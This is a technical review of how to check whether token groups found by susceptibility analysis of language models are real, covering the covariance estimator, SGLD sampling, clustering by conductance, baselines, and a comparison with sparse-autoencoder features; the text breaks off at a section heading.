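# Validating token groups found with susceptibilities when no circuit is known for them

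## Susceptibilities and the token groups they produce

Susceptibilities measure how the parts of a trained language model would respond if its training data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Structural Inference* and took its name from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the rate at which its magnetisation changes with an external field. In a language model, the field corresponds to a small change in the mix of training text, and the response is that of one part of the network, such as an attention head. Each token (a word or word fragment) in a sample of text gets a list of numbers, one for each part of the network, and an analyst can group the tokens with similar lists.

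Many of the groups are easy to name, such as closing brackets, the endings of long words, runs of spaces and full stops. The susceptibilities recovered the attention heads that earlier experiments had shown to complete repeated sequences. Only partial evidence of this kind exists for brackets, and almost none exists for word pieces, spaces and formatting. A researcher who finds a group with little or no such evidence has to decide what else could show that it corresponds to something in the network.

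### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or some white space. The small model in the first susceptibility experiments has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "wavelength" into three (wa, vel, ength). The Pythia models, an open family that researchers use to compare models of different sizes, have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

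Given a context x, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, without receiving the actual next token y as input. Its loss on y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to y, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, to lower the average loss.

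Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Most layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at a single position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes this vector, the residual stream, as the workspace through which heads and MLPs communicate, and treats each head or MLP, together with its weights, as one component. The susceptibility papers use "component" in the same way, although formally any subset of the weights can be one.

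A circuit is a set of components together with the steps they carry out. Researchers confirm a circuit by intervening on the network, for instance by replacing a head's output with zero and measuring how the prediction changes. The standard example is the induction circuit, which completes repeated phrases. If "Prior Art" has appeared earlier in a patent and "Prior" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". A head in an early layer records the previous token at each position. A head in a later layer attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

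### The susceptibility of a component to a token

Let q be the distribution of the training text and q′ some other distribution, such as legal opinions. Suppose a fraction h of the text comes from q′ and the rest from q. The tempered posterior is a probability distribution over the network's weights w, with density proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w)) times a prior. L(w) is the average loss on the mixed text, and the constant nβ sets how sharply the density falls as the loss rises. Raising h changes the loss, which shifts the posterior and with it the average of any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights. The susceptibility of φ is the rate at which this average changes with h at h = 0, divided by nβ.

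The susceptibility can be computed without altering the data. Differentiating the posterior average of φ with respect to h brings a factor of −nβ·ΔL inside the integral, where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, and the normalising constant contributes a matching term. Dividing by nβ gives −(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩), the negative covariance of φ and ΔL, where angle brackets denote averages over the original posterior. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, identify this step with the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics, which relates a system's random fluctuations at equilibrium to its response to a small push. The susceptibility describes how a distribution over weights responds to the altered data, and retraining the network on that data with an optimiser may or may not produce the same change.

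For a single token, let q′ put all its probability on one context x followed by one token y. The loss on q′ is then just the loss on that token, ℓ(w), and the per-token susceptibility of a component C is

χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

The first factor, φ(w), depends on the component. It is restricted to weight settings in which the weights of C have moved and all others have stayed at their trained values w₀, and there it equals L(w) − L(w₀), the resulting increase in average loss. The second factor depends on the token. It is the loss on y after x, relative to the average loss over all text. Repeating the calculation for every component gives the token's susceptibility vector, with one number per component. Stacking the vectors of many tokens gives a table with tokens as rows and components as columns.

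*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the per-sample susceptibility as a density, meaning that the response to any larger change in the data is an average of per-token responses, weighted by how often the new data contain each token. Single tokens are therefore enough to work with. Baker and colleagues checked this numerically by comparing the average per-token value with a separately estimated susceptibility to the whole dataset, for every attention head and every dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the fitted line had a slope of 9.79, where the theory predicts 10.

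Suppose a head's weights help to predict closing brackets. Disturbing those weights raises the loss overall, and raises it on closing brackets by more than the average. The two factors rise together, so their covariance is positive and the minus sign makes the susceptibility negative. Baker and colleagues therefore read a negative value as the component "expressing" the continuation, and a positive value as the component "suppressing" it, either by favouring another continuation or by lowering the probability of this one.

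To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the trained model has an average loss of 2.00, and five samples, each a disturbed version of one head, give the following losses overall and on tokens A, B and C.

| Sample | Average loss L | φ = L − 2.00 | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 3.10 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.08 | 1.02 |
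| 3 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 3.06 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 3.05 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 3.01 | 1.05 |

For token A, subtracting the average loss from the token's loss gives −1.50, −1.44, −1.40, −1.34 and −1.32. These differences rise with φ and their covariance with it is 0.00184, so χ is −0.00184 and the head expresses A. Token B becomes more probable as the head gets worse, and its χ is +0.00164. Token C's loss goes up in every row, so the head's weights do help to predict it, but its χ is +0.0004 because its loss rises more slowly than the average. "Suppression" here can therefore mean only that a component helps a token less than it helps most others. In a preliminary search, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these signs and the neurons that other researchers classify as promoting or suppressing particular outputs.

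A head's susceptibility for the same token can be positive in one context and negative in another. In the small model of Baker and colleagues, one second-layer head has positive values for a slash inside a web address and negative values for the slash in phrases like "saving/committing". A first-layer head has positive values for the word "to" in ordinary prose and negative values for the same letters in a LaTeX command. So the values depend on the context x as well as the token y, as they must for groups of tokens in context to be useful.

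### Drawing the samples

A posterior over all possible weights would give little information about one particular trained network and would be infeasible to sample from. Researchers therefore add a term −(γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² to the exponent, which pulls the samples toward the trained weights w₀. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which alternates small steps toward lower loss with random noise. For the small model, Baker and colleagues set nβ = 30 and γ = 300 and ran four chains of 100 draws for every head. Each component needs its own run, which accounts for most of the cost. They report that covering all the heads of one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

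Such samples may not stay close enough to w₀. Ji and colleagues report that on Pythia-1B, under the standard settings, the draws move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. A pull toward w₀ strong enough to prevent this leaves samples that reflect only the pull. They were studying the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The volume of weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the trained model's shrinks like ε to the power λ, where λ is the LLC. Up to constants, a component's susceptibility approximates the rate at which its LLC changes when the data shift, and both are estimated with the same kind of sampler. The problem may well affect susceptibilities too, though Ji and colleagues did not test them.

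The estimator published by Baker and colleagues uses one set of samples in which only the component's weights vary and another in which all weights vary. It takes the token's average relative loss from the second set. The result equals the plain covariance formula plus a correction, which is ⟨φ⟩ times the difference between the token's average relative loss in the two sets. The part of the correction that comes from the all-weights samples differs between components only in the multiplier ⟨φ⟩, so it adds a scaled copy of the same list of numbers to every column of the table.

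### Models measured so far

The first model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs, so it has 16 components. It was trained on a subset of the Pile, a public collection that includes code, scientific papers, court opinions and web pages. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training, using a table of 260,000 tokens by 16 heads, and repeated the analysis on three more copies trained from different random weights.

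Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to the Pythia family. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 Pile subsets, 780,000 in all, and computed vectors for six models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia-14M has 32 components, the 31M and 70M models have 56 each, the 160M model has 158, and the two largest have 410 each. These counts include more than the attention heads the text mentions. Baker and colleagues count 384 heads in each of the two largest models, which leaves 26 other components. One MLP per layer would account for 24 of these, and the other two are probably the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. According to Ji and colleagues, work with the LLC and related susceptibility methods has since reached a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) of 9 billion.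 The most commonly discussed token groups come from the smallest models.

### Groups from a written rule

The simplest groups are defined without using susceptibilities. An analyst writes rules about strings of characters, uses them to label the tokens in the text, and then looks at where the tokens with each label fall. Baker and colleagues organised their results around six such labels, Wang and colleagues used eight, and Gordon and colleagues used ten.

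| Pattern label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word start | A space followed by letters | " be", " The" |
| Word end | Letters only, where the next token in the text is a formatting token, a delimiter or a space | "inate" in "eliminate" |
| Word part | Letters only, and not a word end | "vel" in "wavelength" |
| Induction | The last token of a sequence x y … x y, where y follows x at most 5% of the time in general | The second "Art" in "Prior Art … Prior Art" |
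| Spacing | Only spaces, newlines, tabs, carriage returns or form feeds | A newline |
| Delimiter | Brackets, alone or joined to other punctuation | ")" or ");" |
| Formatting | Other tokens that mark the structure of a document | A full stop or a comma |
| Numeric | Digits | "2024" |
| Function | Function words | "and" |
| Capitalized | Capitalised words and acronyms | "Denver" |

The full definition of induction also excludes a short list of very common tokens, such as the comma and "and", from either position in the pair. The rules for formatting and delimiters use fixed lists. Baker and colleagues reported only right delimiters in their main results, partly because their vocabulary contains many more closing combinations than opening ones.

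A token can have more than one label. " Denver" is both a word start and capitalised, and it may also be an induction token the second time it follows the same word, so the percentages of tokens with each label can add up to more than 100 for a dataset. Baker and colleagues state that no induction token is also a word part, but their printed definitions allow it. When "wavelength" occurs twice, the second "vel" repeats an earlier pair and is also in the middle of a word. This overlap matters when a study compares the average vectors of two labels, since some of the same tokens may contribute to both averages.

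The label "word end" has a deeper problem. The model receives x and predicts y, but whether y ends a word depends on the token after y. Two texts can agree up to and including the piece "bum" in "album", then continue with a space in one and an "s" in the other. The susceptibility of "bum" depends only on x and y, so it is identical in both texts, yet "bum" is a word end in the first and a word part in the second. No grouping by susceptibility vectors could therefore reproduce the label exactly. If word ends do gather in one region, the cause must be some property of x and y that correlates with ending a word. Wang and colleagues found that tokens with this label range from complete words like "the" and "and" to suffixes like "ical" and "ify".

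The same labeling rule can also pick out rather different events in different vocabularies. Pythia's vocabulary has dedicated tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so one "spacing" token may stand for an entire indentation. In the small model's vocabulary, single spaces are among the most frequent tokens, and a long indentation becomes many predictions in a row.

### Groups from principal components

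Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the rows of a table vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each principal component (PC) of the susceptibility table has a weight for every network component and a coefficient for every token. Baker and colleagues ran the analysis separately on the two layers of their model. The first three PCs accounted for 95.34%, 1.83% and 0.73% of the variance in the first layer, and 99.14%, 0.39% and 0.11% in the second.

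A PC is a direction, so to get a token group from it, the researchers take the tokens with the most extreme coefficients and count how many carry each pattern label. In the version by Wang and colleagues, 30.2% of the most extreme 1% of negative tokens on the first PC are word starts. This step relies on the written rules again, so the name of a PC can be no better than the available labels.

The first PC weights all heads almost evenly, with word endings, induction tokens and right delimiters on the positive side and word starts and spaces on the negative side. Baker and colleagues interpret it as the model having learned to divide text into words. The estimator may also contribute to it, since a term that adds a scaled copy of the same numbers to every column would by itself produce a direction shared by all heads. Determining the size of that contribution would require a separate measurement.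 The second PC separates induction tokens from word endings, and its positive weights fall on the heads of the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues associate the third with bracket matching but describe that link as less clear.

A token group can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. Wang and colleagues found a distinct group of spacing tokens using UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points into two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. That group is not visible in a plot of the first three PCs. Numeric tokens stand out only on the fifth PC, which carries 0.28% of the variance.

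### Groups from conductance

To find groups without relying on written rules or visual judgment, Gordon and colleagues adapted an algorithm that finds well-separated regions of a network graph. Its central quantity is the conductance of a set of points, which is the total weight of the links leaving the set divided by the total weight of all link-ends inside it (or outside it, if that is smaller). Suppose the links within a set have a total weight of 45 and the links leaving it have a total weight of 10. Each internal link has two ends in the set and each leaving link has one, so the denominator is 2 × 45 + 10 = 100 and the conductance is 0.1. A conductance near 0 means the set is well separated, and a random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

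The procedure runs as follows.

1. Rescale every column of the table to mean 0 and variance 1, then shift every row to mean 0. The second operation removes the direction in which all components respond alike. In Pythia-14M the leading direction carries 71% of the variance and would otherwise dominate all distances.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of a link between two points is exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is their distance and σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from each to its own 45th neighbour, so that sparse and dense regions count alike.
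3. Pick an unvisited token at random as a seed. Imagine a random walk along the links which jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at every step, and rank the tokens by how much time the walk spends at each. This is personalised PageRank, and an approximation to it gives a rank to about 10,000 tokens.
4. Move down the ranking, compute the conductance of every initial stretch of it, and keep the stretch with the lowest value.
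5. If that stretch contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the seed lay in the dense main body, so discard all the ranked tokens. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the seed as an isolated point. Otherwise record the stretch as a cluster and mark its tokens as visited.
6. Return to step 3 until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain unvisited.

The early rounds mostly remove the main body, and the clusters come from what is left at its edges. The printed procedure sets no upper limit on conductance, so any set that passes the two size checks enters the list, however poorly separated it is. The pseudocode also removes visited tokens from the pool of possible seeds but not from the graph, so a later cluster could include them again. Gordon and colleagues state that each token belongs to exactly one cluster, so their software presumably does something the pseudocode leaves out.

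In Pythia-14M the procedure found 510 clusters, with an average of 976 tokens each. One contains 7,071 prepositions, and another contains 60 dashes used as separators. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks used as multiplication signs in algebra fall into two clusters, and asterisks used for emphasis fall into a third. Opening parentheses after function names are in a different cluster from those before multiple-choice options. Other clusters group different tokens together, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. The larger models produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

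The language model Claude Opus 4.5 named the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the names by hand. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and judged that in most of them a single theme fits more than 90% of the members. This checks whether people can describe the clusters, but the network may still predict those tokens in a way that the description misses.

### Why similar tokens should have similar vectors

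The theory behind the clusters starts from the data alone, represented as a large table of the probability of each next token after each context. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes, in order of strength. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations.

Gordon and colleagues give a small example about sentences that end in a full stop, with three equally common contexts. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either may follow the third. If the third context splits evenly between the two, the decomposition has two modes. The stronger mode, with singular value 0.71, pairs all three contexts with both continuations equally. The weaker mode, with singular value 0.58, pairs the difference between the first two contexts with the difference between a capitalised word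 and a newline, and gives the third context zero weight.

A particular token y after a particular context x has a propensity for every pair (α, β), where α is a context pattern and β a continuation pattern. It is the loading of x on α multiplied by the loading of y on β. Because covariance is linear, the susceptibility vector of the token splits exactly into a sum over these pairs:

χ(xy) = Σ s(α,β)·χ(α,β) − constant

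The propensities s depend only on the data, while the vectors χ(α,β), which give the components' responses to each pair, also depend on the model. If y follows x for much the same reasons as y′ follows x′, meaning that their propensities nearly agree, then their susceptibility vectors must nearly agree too. This is the argument for expecting clusters to reflect patterns in language.

The reverse inference, from closeness to shared reasons, is weaker. Gordon and colleagues point out that two tokens with different reasons will still lie close together if the model does not respond to the mode that distinguishes them. The formula also compresses a token's propensities, a list at least as long as the vocabulary, into 32 numbers for Pythia-14M or 16 for the small model. Very different lists can therefore end up at nearly the same point, even when the model responds strongly to every mode involved.

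Gordon and colleagues propose that a simple cluster indicates one dominant mode, on which all its members have a strong propensity. Working through their own example with the even split gives a capital after the first context the same propensities on the two matched pairs as a newline after the second, 0.71 and 0.87. The two cases differ only in the crossed pairs, which join the context pattern of one mode to the continuation pattern of the other, and where their values are equally large with opposite signs. Yet in Pythia-14M, capitalised sentence openers and newlines after a full stop fall into separate clusters. If the example is a fair picture of the real case, the crossed pairs must separate them, and matching each cluster to one mode is too simple.

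The formula is also an identity that holds for any network, including an untrained one, so it cannot count as evidence that a given cluster is meaningful. The empirical questions are whether a few modes dominate a token's propensities and whether the model has developed a strong response to them. Researchers must infer the modes of real text from the responses, because nobody has the full table of probabilities needed to compute them. The best support comes from training histories. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens under each label at successive checkpoints. The averages for induction tokens stay small until around step 2,000, rise slowly, and then rise fast before step 10,000, in the period when the induction circuit forms.

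### What "this group is real" can mean

Saying that a group of tokens is real can mean any of four things, each a stronger claim than the last.

The weakest claim is that the grouping is reproducible. Roughly the same tokens end up together if another researcher draws fresh samples, changes the number of neighbours in the graph or retrains the network from a new random start. The alternative explanations are chance and arbitrary settings, and repetition is enough to test them.

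Once a group is shown to be reproducible, the next step is to test whether the model responds to a pattern in the data that its members share. A group could be stable only because its members are all the same token, all rare, or all high in loss, and simpler statistics would then have found it just as well. Ruling this out requires control tokens from outside the group that match its members in identity, frequency and loss. If commas that close a quotation separate from other commas of equal frequency and loss, the model is responding to how the comma is used.

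The claim that a shared set of components handles the pattern needs separate evidence, because a response in the susceptibility table may be spread over the whole network. This is the case for the first principal component, and Wang and colleagues say that no small subset of heads obviously accounts for their spacing tokens. Disabling the proposed components tests the claim. It should damage predictions on the group more than it damages predictions on matched controls, and more than disabling other components damages predictions on the group.

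The strongest claim is that researchers know the specific algorithm, including what each component reads from the residual stream, computes, and passes on. A network may well contain such an algorithm for a pattern whose tokens form no tidy cluster, so the lack of a cluster does not rule out an algorithm. Wang and colleagues write that they lack such an explanation for spaces. Researchers had one for induction before anyone computed a susceptibility.

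## Are the groups stable, and do they beat simple baselines

The weakest of the four claims is that a group is reproducible. Researchers have tested it by changing the sample of tokens, the training run and the size of the model, and have compared the groups with some simple alternatives. These checks don't require knowing how the network predicts the tokens, so they apply to brackets, spaces and word pieces as readily as to induction.

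### New tokens and new training runs

Baker and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis of their 3-million-parameter model with ten separate draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. The weights of the heads and the mix of pattern labels among the extreme tokens changed little from draw to draw. This check varied only the tokens, so it could not detect noise from the weight samples. They also ran the analysis on whole-dataset susceptibilities from 29 training checkpoints, instead of per-token values from the final model. The induction heads again separated from the other second-layer heads.

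Wang and colleagues compared four copies of the same model with different starting weights and orders of training text. UMAP arranges the pattern labels similarly in all four, with word endings along one side, induction tokens along the opposite side and a projecting group of spacing tokens. The average vector for each label also changes similarly during training. This agreement is informative because the copies use their heads differently. Two second-layer heads complete repeated sequences in the first and fourth copies, but only one does in the second and third.

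However, some spacing tokens break away from the main body partway through training in the first two copies but not in the other two. Wang and colleagues did not look for the cause. All four copies have the same tokenizer, architecture and training data, and the comparison covers eight broad labels, judged largely by eye. It supports the stability of the overall layout but leaves open whether a small cluster, such as the 60 separator dashes in Pythia-14M, would reappear in a second training run. A researcher could test this by taking the clusters from one copy, building the neighbour graph from another copy's susceptibilities, and measuring the clusters' conductance in that graph. Gordon and colleagues did this between models of different sizes, with one training run for each size.

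### What a UMAP picture can distort

The four copies share a UMAP layout. In UMAP, the distance between far-apart groups means little, and the points end up about equally dense everywhere, even if the original data are not. If the number of neighbours is set too low, UMAP can also split a continuous mass of points into separate groups.

Wang and colleagues redrew their plots with between 15 neighbours and the equivalent of 8,000, and kept only the features that appeared in every version. The group of spacing tokens was one of them. This check protects against a badly chosen setting, but not against a distortion that every setting produces. The information that separates the spacing tokens from the rest lies in the fourth principal component and beyond, each of which carries 0.33% of the variance or less. Directions with so little variance could come from sampling noise, and a better plot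 cannot rule that out, because every plot uses the same vectors.

Gordon and colleagues avoid UMAP's distortion by searching for clusters in the full susceptibility space and using UMAP only for illustration. Their clusters still depend on the quality of the susceptibility vectors, and therefore on the sampler used to estimate them.

### Sampler settings and correlated draws

Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood, and they name sampling quality as the method's main limitation. Each draw starts where the previous one ended, so successive draws are correlated, and running several chains only partly solves this. The 3M model and Pythia-14M both have 400 draws per component. If two quantities are unrelated, their estimated correlation over N independent draws typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.05 for 400 draws.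 If the 400 correlated draws carry only as much information as 40 independent ones (an effective sample size of 40), the error grows to 0.16. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recommends watching the effective sample size more than the raw number of draws.

Errors of this kind would be correlated across tokens, because every token's value for a given head comes from the same 400 altered copies of the weights. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together over those copies, their estimated susceptibilities will be close, even when both estimates are badly off. A cluster can therefore look tight in one run and merge with its neighbours in the next. Drawing new chains would reveal this, but clustering the same draws again with other settings would not.

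According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) from SGLD with a fixed step size are probably biased however long the chain runs, by an amount that depends on the step size. Researchers usually try many settings and keep a range where the results look steady. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) warns in an appendix that these sweeps find a workable setting but do not prove that the sampler has converged in a neural network. Ji and colleagues found that the standard settings were unsuitable for Pythia-1B.

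A change in settings would alter the token groups only if it changed the tokens' positions relative to one another. The grokking study found that the estimated LLC of one fixed model changes log-linearly with γ, the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. If a change in settings only multiplied a component's whole column of susceptibilities by a constant, the clusters would stay the same, because the clustering procedure rescales every column first.

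There is less evidence on relative positions. *From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarks samplers on deep linear networks, whose true LLCs are known. It scores each sampler on its error and on the share of pairs of estimates that come out in the right order. The estimates vary more from run to run at unusually degenerate weight settings. The closest test to susceptibilities is in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses the covariance between the losses on two examples to predict the effect of leaving one of them out of training. In a toy model, the agreement between prediction and actual retraining changed smoothly as the settings varied. The same experiments favoured RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, over plain SGLD. Gordon and colleagues used RMSProp-SGLD, whereas Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD.

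*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) still listed the robustness of its procedure for choosing settings as future work. A direct test for token groups would be to compute the Pythia-14M table twice from independent chains, then again with γ doubled and halved, and report how often two tokens from one cluster stay together. This would take little compute compared with the original runs on large models.

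### Gaussian noise as a baseline

Any random disturbance of the weights might produce the same groups, in which case the posterior distribution would add nothing. Gordon and colleagues tested this in Pythia-14M by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss's influence and makes the samples plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They kept the tokens, the covariance formula and the clustering procedure the same.

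| Measure in Pythia-14M | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Mean token entropy of a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Token entropy measures how varied the predicted tokens in a cluster are, and it is zero if they are all the same. The components respond much more alike under Gaussian noise, so less information remains after the clustering procedure removes their shared response. The clusters contain about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens (64%) for the posterior samples and about 163,000 (21%) for the noise, calculated by multiplying the number of clusters by their mean size and assuming that they do not overlap.

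The noise still produced 288 clusters, so getting hundreds of clusters from this procedure is weak evidence on its own. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality, and larger, more varied clusters could also come from lumping unrelated tokens together. Their results for quotation marks are better evidence. With posterior samples, opening and closing marks fall into separate clusters, and one of the closing clusters contains several forms, such as a mark on its own and a mark joined to a comma. With Gaussian noise, opening and closing marks do not separate.

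The comparison is weakened because the noise and the posterior samples differ in size as well as shape. For a bowl-shaped loss, a formula in Ji and colleagues implies that the data restrain the posterior samples only along directions whose curvature exceeds γ/nβ, which is 300/3 = 100 for Pythia-14M. The noise behaves almost like the posterior samples along flatter directions, but it moves further along steeper ones and presumably does more damage there. Enough damage to any component may raise the loss on nearly all tokens, which would make the components look alike. A fairer baseline would shrink the noise until it raised the average loss by the same amount as the posterior samples do. If the quotation marks still failed to separate under that noise, the shape of the loss around the trained weights would probably explain the difference from the posterior samples.

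### The same clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues also measured the conductance of the 510 Pythia-14M clusters in neighbour graphs built from five larger models, using the same 780,000 tokens in context. Conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. Low scores in the other models are better evidence than low scores in the Pythia-14M graph, which are guaranteed because the procedure chose the clusters for their low conductance there.

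Random sets, however, are a weak baseline. If a random set contains a fraction f of all the points, about a fraction f of its links stay inside it, so its conductance is about 1 − f. For 976 tokens out of 780,000, that is 0.999. Now take 1,000 commas, selected only because they are commas, and suppose that 9 of each comma's 45 neighbours are also in the set. If all links have equal weight, the conductance is 36/45 = 0.8, far below the random score, even though four-fifths of the links lead out of the set. A group held together only by a common token would probably also persist in the larger Pythia models, because they have the same tokenizer and training data as the smallest.

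Running the full clustering procedure on the larger models gave fewer clusters, and most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

| Model | nβ | Sampler steps between draws | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 160 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 160 | 249 |

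A larger model should have learned more patterns, so the fall in the number of clusters probably reflects the measurement. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that a response to more patterns may blur the clusters. The number of components cannot fully explain the fall, since the 31M and 70M models both have 56 and differ by 104 clusters. The sampler settings also changed from model to model, which makes the counts hard to compare. However, the original clusters survived the change of settings as well as the change of model, which makes their persistence slightly more impressive.

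### The same token in different contexts

The context tests, such as the splits among asterisks and among opening parentheses, are useful because token identity alone cannot explain why copies of the same token end up in different groups. Gordon and colleagues report similar splits between dollar signs that open and close LaTeX formulas, between "00" in times and in hexadecimal numbers, and between full stops used as decimal points and those that end sentences.

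Some of these tests are less strict than they look, because Pythia's vocabulary has separate tokens for a symbol with and without a space in front. The parenthesis in "f(x)" has no space before it, but the one that opens the first option after a question does. An opening quotation mark in prose also tends to follow a space, while a closing one does not. Part of the separation may therefore arise because the two uses of a symbol are different tokens.

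The preceding token is another simple explanation. In a time, "00" follows a colon, and in a hexadecimal number it follows "0x", so a table of adjacent token pairs would separate the two uses without wider context. The slash is harder to explain this way because it falls into different clusters in fractions and in dates, although it usually follows a digit in both.

The same explanation could apply to the clusters that combine different tokens. In the cluster of variable names, for example, a multiplication sign precedes every token. Most clusters are also far less varied than this one. The mean entropy of 1.23 is equivalent to 2.3 equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is nats. The clusters are still more varied than those from the earlier method of Michaud and colleagues, which groups tokens by the gradients of their loss. Gordon and colleagues note that this earlier method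 mostly yields clusters around a single predicted token.

### Reading the clusters by hand

Gordon and colleagues mention a hand check of 30 random clusters, but their appendix documents only a smaller one, covering 30 contexts from each of twelve clusters. They chose some of the twelve at random and others for their varied tokens or as good examples of a type. Seven of the twelve, including all the random ones, matched their theme in more than 90% of cases. The cluster for the closing bracket of an HTML tag matched in 29 of 30. The worst match was a cluster of 5,122 tokens labelled "capital letters, often in names", where only 15 of the 27 clear cases fitted.

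The check measures how many members of a cluster fit its description, but not how many tokens outside the cluster would fit it equally well. For example, one cluster of 226 tokens is described as "'will' in diverse contexts", and nearly all its sampled members are "will". But most of the sampled sentences announce planned research, as in grant applications. The description omits this, so it doesn't distinguish these tokens from other uses of "will" in the data. A stricter check would give a reader the description and a mixture of members and similar non-members, and ask which tokens belong to the cluster.

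### Matched control tokens

Matched controls would deal with the objections about token identity, adjacent tokens and random sets. A test for a group that separates one use of a token from another could run as follows.

1. Find the group with one set of weight samples, and build the neighbour graph from a fresh set or from another model, so that the group gains no advantage from having been selected.
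2. For each member, pick a token outside the group with the same token identity, the same preceding token and a similar loss, from the same dataset and at a similar position in its text.
3. Measure the conductance of the group and of the control set, which has the same size.
4. Swap members and controls at random within the pairs, several thousand times, and record the conductance each time. The group passes if its real conductance is lower than nearly all of these.

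Position is worth controlling for because Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, especially for some second-layer heads. An induction token always follows an earlier copy of the same pair, so it tends to appear later in the text than an average token. Loss seems less of a concern, because they found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss. Matching on loss is still worth the small effort, since a low linear correlation for single heads does not rule out a more complicated dependence across the whole susceptibility vector.

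Groups that combine different tokens need controls matched on frequency, because exact matching on token identity is impossible. For "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, the controls would be other words that often follow a subject and have similar frequency and loss, such as "has" or "was". The full description of that cluster also includes "is", so its theme may be verbs after a subject rather than modal verbs in particular.

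Some groups cannot be compared with controls. One cluster consists of the word "on" in the phrase "based on". If it contains nearly every "on" that follows "based", too few remain outside the cluster to serve as controls. Such a group may reflect a real response of the model, but a table of common word pairs would have produced the same group, so susceptibilities add little beyond what the table shows.

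### Which claims this evidence can reach

There is good evidence that the broad layout of the 3M model is reproducible, and fairly good evidence that the Pythia-14M clusters as a whole are, since their tokens also group together in five other models. Confirming any single cluster still requires repeating the analysis with new weight samples.

The evidence partly supports the claim that the model responds to a pattern common to a cluster's members. The contrast with Gaussian noise makes it unlikely that the tokens and the clustering procedure would separate the quotation marks on their own, and the slashes suggest that the model responds to how a token is used. Until someone runs the matched controls, token identity and the preceding token could still explain most of the other clusters. They could also explain the 50.8% of clusters that match a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network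 that splits a model's activations into rarely active directions.

Nothing here bears on which components handle a pattern, or on the algorithm they carry out.

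## Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

Another way to test a cluster is to look for the same tokens with a different method. Susceptibilities come from disturbing a network's weights and recording how its losses change. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead search for recurring directions in the activations, the vectors the network computes as it processes text. Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 Pythia-14M clusters with SAE features and found a matching feature for 259 of them (50.8%). This is the only published comparison of the two methods, and its usefulness for brackets, spaces and formatting tokens depends on what counted as a match.

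### How a sparse autoencoder works

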